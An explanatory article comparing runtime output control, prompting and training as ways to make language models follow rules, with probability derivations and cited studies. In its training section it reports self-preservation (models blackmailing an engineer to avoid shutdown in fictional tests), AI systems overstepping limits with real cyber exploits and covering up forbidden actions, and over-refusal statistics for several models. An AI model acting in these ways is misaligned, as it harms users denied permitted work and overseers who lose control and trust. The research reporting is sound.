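# Runtime output control compared with prompting and training for reliable language model behaviour

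## Where a rule can be applied, and what reliable means

Runtime output control is any mechanism outside a language model's weights and prompt that restricts, selects or blocks the model's output while it runs. It is one of three ways to make a model follow a rule. In prompting, the easiest of the three, a developer writes the rule into the text the model receives. Training-based alignment changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it tends to behave as wanted. A rule might require a reply to be valid computer-readable data, a health chatbot to avoid discussing doses, or an agent to get a person's approval before it deletes anything.

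*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) observes that companies mostly combine these methods. That is sensible engineering, but it makes it hard to tell which method is responsible for the result.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text. For the Claude models a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

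p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

One prompt can lead to many different answers, some of them very rare. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token, and at zero it chooses the most probable one. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at zero.

A rule enters this picture as a set. Let A be the set of outputs that the rule allows. The violation rate on a prompt is then the total probability of everything outside A:

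v(x) = sum of p(y | x) over all y not in A

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured quantities of this kind directly in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and counted how often seven unwanted behaviours appeared. Each was something a simple text search could detect, such as a profane word or a Chinese character. Across the 108 combinations of prompt and behaviour that occurred often enough to measure, the rates ranged from about one in ten to one in 100,000. Someone who tried a prompt from the bottom of that range a few hundred times would almost certainly conclude that the behaviour never happens.

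An "output" can be more than a single answer. For an agent, a model that can use tools, it is a series of actions. For a tutoring or therapy chatbot, it may be the whole conversation, since Ramnauth and colleagues argue that harm in such settings often builds up over many turns that are each acceptable on their own. The set A then consists of conversations, which makes it much harder to write down.

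### One request, followed through the system

Suppose an outdoor shop runs a chat assistant on its website, and the owner doesn't want it to ever name a rival shop, Norvik. A customer asks, "Where else could I buy these boots?"

The shop's software first puts that question into a longer text that begins with the shop's instructions, including "Never mention Norvik." This longer text is the prompt, the x in the formula. The instruction changes the context but not the model, and it usually makes the name much less probable. Software that screens or rewrites the customer's message also acts at this point.

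The text then goes to the model. If somebody has trained the model on answers that avoid the name, its weights are different, and the same x gives a different distribution. This training happened weeks or months before the customer arrived, and it affects every request.

Output control starts once the model has produced probabilities for the next token. Constrained decoding acts on each token, removing any continuation that would spell out the name Norvik. Rejection sampling waits for the complete answer and draws another if the name appears. Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and returns the one that a scoring model ranks highest. An output classifier, which is a separate model or a small detector on the main model's internal activations, can block the answer. For agents, an action gate checks each proposed action in code before it runs. None of these methods changes the model's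 weights, so a model that would have named Norvik one time in fifty still has that tendency, and the control must keep the name from reaching the customer.

### Wrong definitions and weak enforcement

A line of code can check the Norvik rule exactly, by testing whether an answer contains the string and so whether it is in A, but no line of code can do this for a rule such as "no dangerous advice." The same answer about the largest safe dose of a painkiller can be useful to the parent of a feverish child and harmful when given to someone else. Whoever builds the system therefore has to use an approximation of the rule, such as a list of phrases, a written policy or a classifier trained on labelled examples.

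A safety rule can fail in its definition or in its enforcement, a distinction Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) draw in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They separate the true set of unsafe outputs from the approximation a developer uses. If a harmful answer lies outside the approximation, the definition has failed, even though the system worked as built. If the answer lies inside the approximation and the system still emits it, enforcement has failed. Better policies and labels improve the definition but not its enforcement.

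Kim and colleagues studied enforcement alone by banning a single word, a rule whose definition cannot be disputed. They also worked with existing safety benchmarks, including DecodingTrust, which counts an answer as toxic if an automatic scorer, Perspective API, rates it above 0.5. They ran the same scorer on the models' output and replaced every answer above the threshold with a stock refusal. Toxicity on the benchmark fell to zero, from 41.0% for GPT-4 and 92.1% for Claude, with no loss on a standard reading-comprehension test.

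The result was bound to be zero because the filter and the benchmark shared a definition. It shows perfect enforcement but gives no evidence that 0.5 is the right threshold. A definition can also be far too broad. When Kim and colleagues filtered with the classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. The models in these tests are now old, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

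Output control can enforce a definition very tightly, but somebody has to supply the definition in a form that software can check. Training uses examples and preferences, so it can teach a model a concept that nobody has managed to write down, but then nobody can identify the concept's exact boundary.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a system reliable may be making any of three claims, and the claims differ greatly in strength.

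The weakest sense of "reliable" is a low average violation rate, where few outputs fall outside A in ordinary use. Most tests measure this rate, and it depends heavily on which requests the testers regard as ordinary.

A stronger claim is that the rate stays low under attack, when someone is searching for inputs that make the system fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a forbidden output. An average failure rate is a poor guide to it because attackers do not pick their requests at random. A system that always breaks its rule on one prompt in a million has a very low average failure rate, but once somebody finds that prompt and shares it, anyone who has it can make the system fail every time.

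A guarantee, by contrast, means that no input leads to an output outside A. Testing alone cannot establish this. It has to follow from how the system works, and it holds only as long as its assumptions do. Ramnauth and colleagues judge that most existing safeguards for language models reduce risk empirically but provide no guarantee, and that the exceptions rely on explicit assumptions, such as a restricted set of actions.

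Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes a guarantee that customers can already buy. The feature uses constrained decoding to make replies fit a schema, which is a formal description of the required fields and their types. The guarantee covers only form, so a reply can have a number in its price field, as the schema requires, and the number can still be wrong.

### What repetition does to a small rate

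A violation rate of 0.1% sounds low. If calls are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a violation is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one violation is the remainder:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The same 63% comes up whenever the number of calls is about one divided by the rate, as the diagonal of this table shows.

| Violation rate per call | At least one in 100 calls | In 1,000 calls | In 100,000 calls |
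|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any violation in a million calls below 1%, a system needs a violation rate of about one in 100 million. For agents, the risk builds up within a single task, which may take dozens of steps. At a violation rate of 0.1% per step, a 50-step task has a 4.9% chance of at least one violation.

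Real queries differ in how likely they are to produce the unwanted behaviour, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the more general formula for this case. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one occurrence is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest pᵢ.

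Failures do seem to cluster. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter score that gives credit only when a model succeeds on all ten closely related versions of a prompt. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and the open model Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%. If the ten versions had been independent trials at the ordinary accuracy, the scores would have been about 66% and 16%. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often models fail on repeated, similar requests. Qwen3-32B's drop was still large, even without an attacker.

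The same arithmetic explains why testing misses rare failures. If the true violation rate is one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries will find no violations about 90% of the time, but a million calls after release will produce about 100. Jones and colleagues get more from a small test by measuring each query's probability of failure, rather than only whether it passes or fails, and extrapolating how the largest probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but a pass/fail test of the same size that finds no violations provides no forecast.

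How much reliability matters depends on what happens when the rule is broken. A badly formatted reply only means trying again, but it may be impossible to recover a deleted database.

### Why over-refusal belongs beside the violation rate

A system that answers "I don't know" to everything has a violation rate of zero. Kim and colleagues call such a system "perfectly safe but useless." Any method can lower its violation rate by refusing more requests, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, which is refusing or blocking requests that the rule allows.

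Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, show how misleading the first number can be by itself. They tested agents on simulated personnel and server-administration tasks. In 120 hazardous scenarios, something necessary was missing, such as a required detail or the user's approval, and the agent should have stopped. In 24 safe scenarios, which were matched versions of hazardous ones, the user had supplied what was missing and the agent should have gone ahead. Their safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped, and their usability rate is the share of safe scenarios in which it carried out the task.

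With no special instructions, GPT-4o had a safety rate of 53.3% and a usability rate of 79.2%. Adding a safety policy to the prompt raised safety to 83.3% but reduced usability to 4.2%, or one scenario out of 24. The agent was declining nearly everything, including actions that the user had explicitly approved, which the safety rate alone would not show.

For GPT-5.4-mini, however, the prompt policy raised both rates, although it gained only two scenarios on usability, whereas GPT-4o lost eighteen. Task-completion scores have the opposite fault. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point to graders for web agents that give zero both to an agent that holds back and to one that leaks the user's credit card.

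### Who can use which method

The company that trains and hosts a model can use all three methods, but its customers mostly cannot. A business that reaches a model through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, can write any prompt, check the answers, request new ones, and check the model's calls to the business's own tools before running them. It can control individual tokens only where the provider offers this, as Anthropic does for schemas.

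Retraining is the main obstacle, and some providers have been reducing access to it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. The Claude API does not currently offer fine-tuning, although Anthropic invites interested customers to ask. Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. That model is a generation behind the Gemini 4 line, which Google was rolling out on the same platform that month.

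Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own machines can prompt it, retrain it and control every token it generates. They can also leave out any safeguard that is not in the weights, such as an external filter, which is a separate program. So a hosted service can apply a filter to all its users, but the same filter is optional for anyone who downloads the model. Behaviour trained into the weights comes with the download, but whoever has the weights can retrain the model.

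## Prompting and training: why violations become rarer but remain possible

Prompting and training both change the probabilities from which software samples a model's answer. Either can make a forbidden answer very unlikely, which is enough for many purposes, but neither reduces its probability to zero.

### Prompting as conditioning

A language model processes an instruction as part of the same token sequence as the rest of its input. The shop puts "Never mention Norvik" before the customer's question, and the model computes its probabilities from the whole sequence. If x is the prompt without the instruction, s is the instruction and y is the response, conditioning on s changes the response distribution from p(y | x) to p(y | s, x).

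The instruction works because the model has learned in training that the text after an instruction usually complies with it. But other text in the sequence also affects the probabilities, such as a customer's three requests for the names of other shops that sell the boots, and no part of the computation enforces the instruction.

The last step before each draw shows why the effect is never absolute. For every token i in its vocabulary the model produces a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

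p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + …)

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. If the instruction lowers the score of the token that begins "Norvik" from 2 to −10, the exponential of that score shrinks by a factor of about 160,000, but the token keeps some probability. Retraining changes the scores but not the softmax, so it can't reduce a token's probability to zero either.

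In practice, very small probabilities can become zero. Computers can round them down, many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, and temperature zero keeps only the most likely token. These settings discard tokens because they are unlikely, whether or not they break a rule. If a forbidden token is the most likely one, temperature zero makes the violation almost certain.

Prompting still has large practical advantages. A developer can change a rule in seconds, pays only for a few extra tokens per request, and can ask for qualities that no program can check, such as tact.

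### Instructions in a long conversation

People rarely give all their instructions at the start. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) simulated users who added, changed and withdrew formatting rules during a conversation. In half of the dialogues, they also switched to an unrelated request before coming back. Typical rules were to stay under 80 words or to end with a set phrase, so code could check every answer. No more than three rules applied at once.

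Varshney and Yadav first ran 240 of these dialogues with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, without further training. The model followed 88.7% of the rules in force at the first turn, but only 65.3% by the eighth. It also kept applying rules that the user had withdrawn, a mistake they call relapse, in about 11% of the cases where this was possible. Only 27.5% of the dialogues contained no broken rules and no relapses.

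Having the model keep notes on its rules can reduce adherence. When Varshney and Yadav added an instruction to write out the current rules before each answer, every measure got worse. Overall adherence fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, relapse rose to 16.2%, and the share of faultless dialogues dropped to 8.8%. The notes were the problem, since they matched the true list of rules only 0.3% of the time. The model left rules out, confused one kind with another, invented rules from the subject matter of the task, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty.

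When software compiled an accurate list of the active rules and put it into every prompt, adherence on a separate set of 300 dialogues rose from 79.9% to 87.7%. A second version of the list also included the withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. With that version, relapse into following withdrawn rules rose to 38.0%, nearly three times the rate with no list. Naming a rule to cancel it apparently made this model more likely to apply it.

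An 8-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier, and Varshney and Yadav expect that stronger models may relapse much less. Their result is best read as a warning against the habit of answering every failure by adding another sentence to the prompt.

### Many instructions at once

The other way to overload a prompt is to put many rules into it from the start. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve rules. Code could check all 36 kinds of rule, and the prompt generator rejected combinations that no answer could satisfy.

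The average chance of following any one rule fell steadily as the number of rules, k, went up:

chance per rule ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each added rule therefore cut the success rate on every rule to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight on only 5.7% of prompts. Failures on different rules in the same answer were nearly independent, so a model's chance of following every rule is roughly the product of its chances of following each one. The 5.7% average is well above 0.41⁸ (less than 0.1%) because the pool mixes strong and weak models, and a model that follows each rule 80% of the time would follow all eight on 17% of prompts. GPT-5.5, the best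 model in the study, followed all the rules on less than half of prompts when given seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which will presumably follow more rules, but the same multiplication applies to them.

Compliance depends heavily on the kind of rule. When the only instruction was to avoid a given word, the models complied 98% of the time, and across prompts of all lengths they complied 90% of the time on average. The shop's Norvik rule is of this kind, which prompting handles well. Compliance with a rule that fixed the number of paragraphs fell from 100% when it was the only instruction to 40% on average. Compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words, perhaps because the model has to keep track of a structural rule through the whole answer.

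Some failures had mundane causes. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer about half of the prompts they failed, although all of those prompts had valid answers. Long lists of harmless formatting rules caused these over-refusals.

Vasileva also tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first made no consistent difference. A second pass, in which the model checked and revised its own answer, added 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. The third remedy generated five answers and counted a success if any of them followed every rule. Its largest gains were 22 to 24 points, but would have been 51 to 54 if the five attempts had been independent. The five answers almost always differed, but they tended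 to contain the same failure.

Failures are independent between rules, yet they repeat between attempts because each attempt uses the same prompt. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of its prompts and always fails on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, and allowing five attempts per prompt leaves it at 50%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 97%. Vasileva's models were somewhere between full repetition and full independence.

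The main tests in both studies also used the most probable token at every step. The violations in those tests therefore did not come from randomly sampling unlikely tokens, and a lower temperature would not have prevented them.

### Two ways of changing the weights

Training can raise the chance of following each rule, which Vasileva identifies as the only thing that shifts the limit substantially. The simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, begins with examples of good answers. For an example answer y to a prompt x, the training software computes a loss:

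loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which makes the example answer more probable. Since probabilities add up to one, the other answers together become less probable. But the loss has no term for any particular bad answer. A thousand helpful replies that happen to omit Norvik are consistent with both a rule against naming Norvik and a rule against naming anybody, so the model has to infer the right rule from what the examples have in common.

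Reinforcement learning from feedback adds information about bad answers. The model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Another model that applies a written standard, or a program that scores compliance with a rule, can replace the people.

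Reward models make mistakes, and a model trained hard enough against one will find them, for instance by producing strange text that scores well for no good reason. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

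KL(q ‖ p) = sum over y of q(y | x) × log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Here p is the reference model and q is the new one. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(q) = average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The number β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its old behaviour, even where departing from it would earn more reward.

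### The best result that training can reach

The quantity J has an exact maximum, and a short derivation finds it. Take the reference distribution, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and divide by whatever number Z(x) makes the results add up to one:

q\*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

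r(x, y) = β log [q\*(y | x) / p(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression into J in place of the reward makes the terms in p cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals q\*. So q\* is the best possible outcome of this kind of training.

In q\*, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), which is positive for any finite reward. An answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible afterwards. Only a reward of minus infinity would remove it. Giving that reward to every answer outside the allowed set A would produce the reference distribution restricted to A and rescaled to sum to one. Fine-tuning alone provably cannot match that distribution in general.

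The formula also gives the size of the improvement. Suppose every allowed answer earns the same reward, and every violation earns g less. If the reference model's violation rate on a prompt is v, the rate after ideal training is

v′ = v / (v + (1 − v) × exp(g/β))

With g = 5 and β = 1, exp(g/β) is about 148, so training divides the odds of a violation by about 148. If the reference model breaks the rule 5% of the time on a prompt, training lowers the rate to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 148), or about 0.035%. If the reference model breaks the rule 99% of the time, the same training lowers the rate only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 148), or about 40%, because the odds started at 99 to 1.

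| Violation rate before training | After, with g/β = 5 | After, with g/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.00005% |
| 5% | 0.035% | 0.0002% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.45% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 4.3% |

A low average violation rate can hide a few prompts that still often produce violations. If one prompt in 1,000 has a reference rate of 99% and all the others have 5%, training with g/β = 5 cuts the average violation rate from 5.1% to 0.075%. But more than half of the remaining violations come from that one prompt in 1,000, and an attacker who finds it needs only two or three tries on average to get a violation.

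A larger reward gap or a smaller β lowers the violation rate in every row. To reach the rate of one in 100 million needed for a million calls, g/β has to be about 15.5 on the 5% prompt and about 23 on the 99% prompt. But a higher g/β also amplifies the reward model's errors. If the model wrongly gives a useless answer five extra points, the odds of that answer rise by the same factor of 148.

This is a best case, because it assumes that the reward separates violations from allowed answers on every prompt and that training reaches the optimum. If the reward model gives a violation the same reward as the allowed answers, g is zero for that violation and its odds against them do not change. Training also covers only a limited set of prompts. Improvements spread to new prompts because the same weights produce all the answers, but the derivation does not determine how far they spread.

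### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts from a common assumption about preferences, namely that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into one between zero and one. The expression for the reward in the derivation above can replace both r(a) and r(b). The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss for a pair in which a is the better answer becomes

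loss = −log σ( β log [q(a | x)/p(a | x)] − β log [q(b | x)/p(b | x)] )

Reducing this loss raises the probability of a compared with that of b, with both measured relative to the reference model. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method gives the model a specific bad answer to move away from.

StateWise shows how much that can matter, because Varshney and Yadav used the two methods one after the other. They first fine-tuned the 8B model to list the active rules and write answers that obeyed them. For the second round of examples, the model generated its own answers, and a program discarded any that broke an active rule or applied a withdrawn one. The model now listed the active rules exactly at 92% of turns on the kinds of rule it had trained on, but it still often applied withdrawn rules in its answers, about twice as often as before.

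The second method was DPO on 931 pairs, most of which paired an answer that applied a withdrawn rule with a fully correct one. Training took 59 steps and 17 minutes. The table shows the results on 300 new dialogues, which included six kinds of rule that the model had never trained on.

| Version of the 8B model | Active rules followed | Relapse | Faultless dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
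| Untrained, with an accurate list of active rules in the prompt | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |

Varshney and Yadav attribute the result in the third row to the filter, which removed relapses from the examples, so the model never saw one marked as wrong. Two further experiments support this explanation. DPO had no effect when they swapped the labels on half of the pairs, so the improvement did not come from extra training alone. When they used only pairs about active rules, relapse rose to 28.4%, because a model that gets better at obeying rules also keeps following old ones.

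By the end of DPO, the model ranked essentially all of its training pairs correctly, but it still relapsed in 9.4% of cases on new dialogues, compared with 4.2% on dialogues that used only familiar kinds of rule. In a repeat with a different random seed, the model again relapsed much less than it had after the supervised stage, but the improvement over the untrained model was too small to rule out chance. A prompt with an accurate list worked about as well as training on faultless dialogues, but the list came from software that had a complete and accurate record of every change the user made. A real system would have to extract those changes from ordinary speech.

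Training also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a standard test of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained model's weights with the original ones brought the score back up to 70.6%. It also raised the rate of faultless dialogues on the same 300 dialogues to 41.3%, higher than any version in the table, but relapse rose again, to 15.2%. Mixing general instructions into the training data might avoid this trade-off, but Varshney and Yadav did not try it.

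### How far training reaches

The strongest argument for training is that a model that has learned a principle may apply it in situations its developers never imagined. A runtime check will miss some harmful actions, because nobody can list every situation in which an agent might take one. Trained behaviour also stays with the model when its weights are released, whereas output filters may not.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence on whether models learn principles in this way. Some of its Claude 4 models had behaved badly in fictional tests where an AI agent could protect itself or its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' safety examples had been chats without tools, but the tests had the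 model act through tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about rogue AI. In the formula, such a test is a prompt with a high reference rate, on which safety training had little effect.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios much like the tests. Average misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an instruction about ethics and openness in the prompt, and trained on the answers without the instruction, which moves the effect of the prompt into the weights. The new answers explained why the assistant declined, whereas the old ones had often just avoided the temptation without comment. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly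 three times as much data.

The most surprising dataset contained no agents, only chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The quality of the answers made a great difference. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

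Training on the advice data also gave better results on a broader automated audit. This comparison matters more, because training on test-like scenarios had reduced misbehaviour in the test without improving behaviour on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this sort of training is risky because it spoils the test. The developer can then no longer rely on the test to detect the problem, most of which remains.

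In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Training can therefore improve behaviour in situations that the examples don't cover, and the extent of the improvement seems to depend on whether the examples convey reasons. Some violations remained after training, at a rate of 19% in these experiments and about 1% in the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the full set of these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in other situations.

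Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

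The two accounts are more compatible than they may seem. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and reported which ones led to behaviour that generalised, and some that failed had looked sensible beforehand. Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. A developer who trains a model on a principle can't tell from the training data whether the model has learned the principle or something narrower, so they have to test it on situations the training left out.

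### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also try to prevent a behaviour by never teaching the model what that behaviour requires. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, and tried to preserve its general programming ability.

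The approach is especially attractive for open releases, because a model that has learned to refuse still has the skill, and someone with the weights may be able to train the refusal away. Moonshot had reason to worry about this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators found that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

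Removing the material on how to attack software had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the new model was still much better at attacking software. Finding a flaw in a program draws on much the same knowledge as writing and repairing programs, and Moonshot wanted to keep that knowledge.

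Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing weights with more hacking ability than existing open models already had. By its own measure it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. But removing training data was a weak way to enforce a rule against helping with cyberattacks, because most of the ability remained and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on the missing material.

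## Constrained decoding: blocking invalid tokens during generation

A prompt or further training can make a forbidden token very unlikely, but the softmax still gives it some probability. In constrained decoding, software runs before each sampling step and sets the probability of every token that would break a formal rule to zero.

### From a schema to a mask

The developer must first write the rule in a form that software can check piece by piece. This is usually a schema for JSON, the most common format for passing data between programs, or a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text. Software then compiles the rule into an automaton. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook definition of an automaton, which has a finite set of states, an alphabet, a table of transitions between states, a start state, and some accepting states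 in which the text is complete.

Suppose the shop wants every reply to look like `{"price": 89}`. The start state allows only an opening brace. When the automaton is partway through the number, another digit leaves it in the same state, a closing brace takes it to an accepting state, and a letter has no transition.

Since one token can contain several characters, the software runs each token in the vocabulary through the automaton, character by character, and keeps the tokens that don't get stuck. It can do much of this work in advance and store the results. Generation then repeats four steps:

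1. The model computes a probability for every token.
2. The software looks up which tokens the current state allows and sets the rest to zero. This is the mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to one again.
4. It draws a token, adds it to the text and moves the automaton to its new state.

For an allowed token i, the new probability is

q(token i) = p(token i) / Z

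Z is the share of probability the model had already given to allowed tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls it the feasible mass. It explains most of what can go wrong with constrained decoding.

A finite automaton can't handle data with no limit on nesting depth, because it would need a new state for each unclosed bracket. OpenAI therefore compiles schemas into context-free grammars, which allow a structure to contain others of the same kind (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024).

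A small automaton is enough to enforce the Norvik rule. Its state is how many of the opening letters of "Norvik" the text ends with, from zero to five, and the mask removes any token that would complete the word. This works however the model splits the name into tokens.

### What the guarantee covers

Every finished answer satisfies the rule, whatever the prompt, because the mask depends only on the rule and the text generated so far. This includes adversarial prompts.

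Services stop generating at a maximum length, and an answer cut off there may not satisfy the required format. Half a JSON object, for example, isn't valid JSON. OpenAI lists such cutoffs among the cases in which its output can fail to match the schema. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, had the open model Qwen3.5-27B write its reasoning and answer inside a JSON object, on a puzzle about the last letters of eight names. Even with invalid tokens masked, software could read only 93.8% of the results, probably because the others reached the maximum length. Cutting an answer short can't violate a ban on a word, because if the complete answer avoids "Norvik", so does any part of it.

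The guarantee also assumes that the mask is exact, meaning it allows a token only if some valid ending still exists. With a looser check, the model can reach a point where no valid ending is possible. The guarantee also has practical exceptions. OpenAI supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and it lets a model refuse an unsafe request instead of filling in the fields.

The mask controls which strings a model can write, but the model can often express the same meaning with different ones. For example, an assistant that can't write "Norvik" can still recommend the big boot shop by the station. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then used a mask that allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B still conveyed the right sentiment 83.4% of the time, compared with 92.6% when it could use the labels.

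### How masking distorts the distribution

Masking works on one token at a time, which changes the relative probabilities of the valid answers. Suppose the assistant must recommend a boot by name, and the grammar lists the boots in stock. Without a mask, the model begins with "Trail" 90% of the time and "Summit" 10% of the time. After "Trail", it nearly always writes "master" and writes "head" 1% of the time. The Trailmaster is out of stock, so the Trailhead is the only valid name that begins with "Trail". "Summit" is a complete name, and that boot is in stock.

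Conditioning the model on the rule means keeping the valid answers in their original proportions, as if one generated many complete answers and threw away the invalid ones. The Trailhead's share would then be

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8.3%

Masking gives a very different result. Both first tokens can lead to a valid name, so the mask leaves them at 90% and 10%. After "Trail", it removes "master" and gives all the probability to "head".

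| Answer | Model alone | True conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailmaster (out of stock) | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trailhead | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Summit | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

The general formula for the probability of a valid answer under masking is

q(y | x) = p(y | x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …)

where each Z is the feasible mass at one step on the way to that answer. True conditioning divides every valid answer by the same number, here 0.109. Masking divides the Trailhead by 0.01 and the Summit by 1, so the answer that needed the most forcing gains the most.

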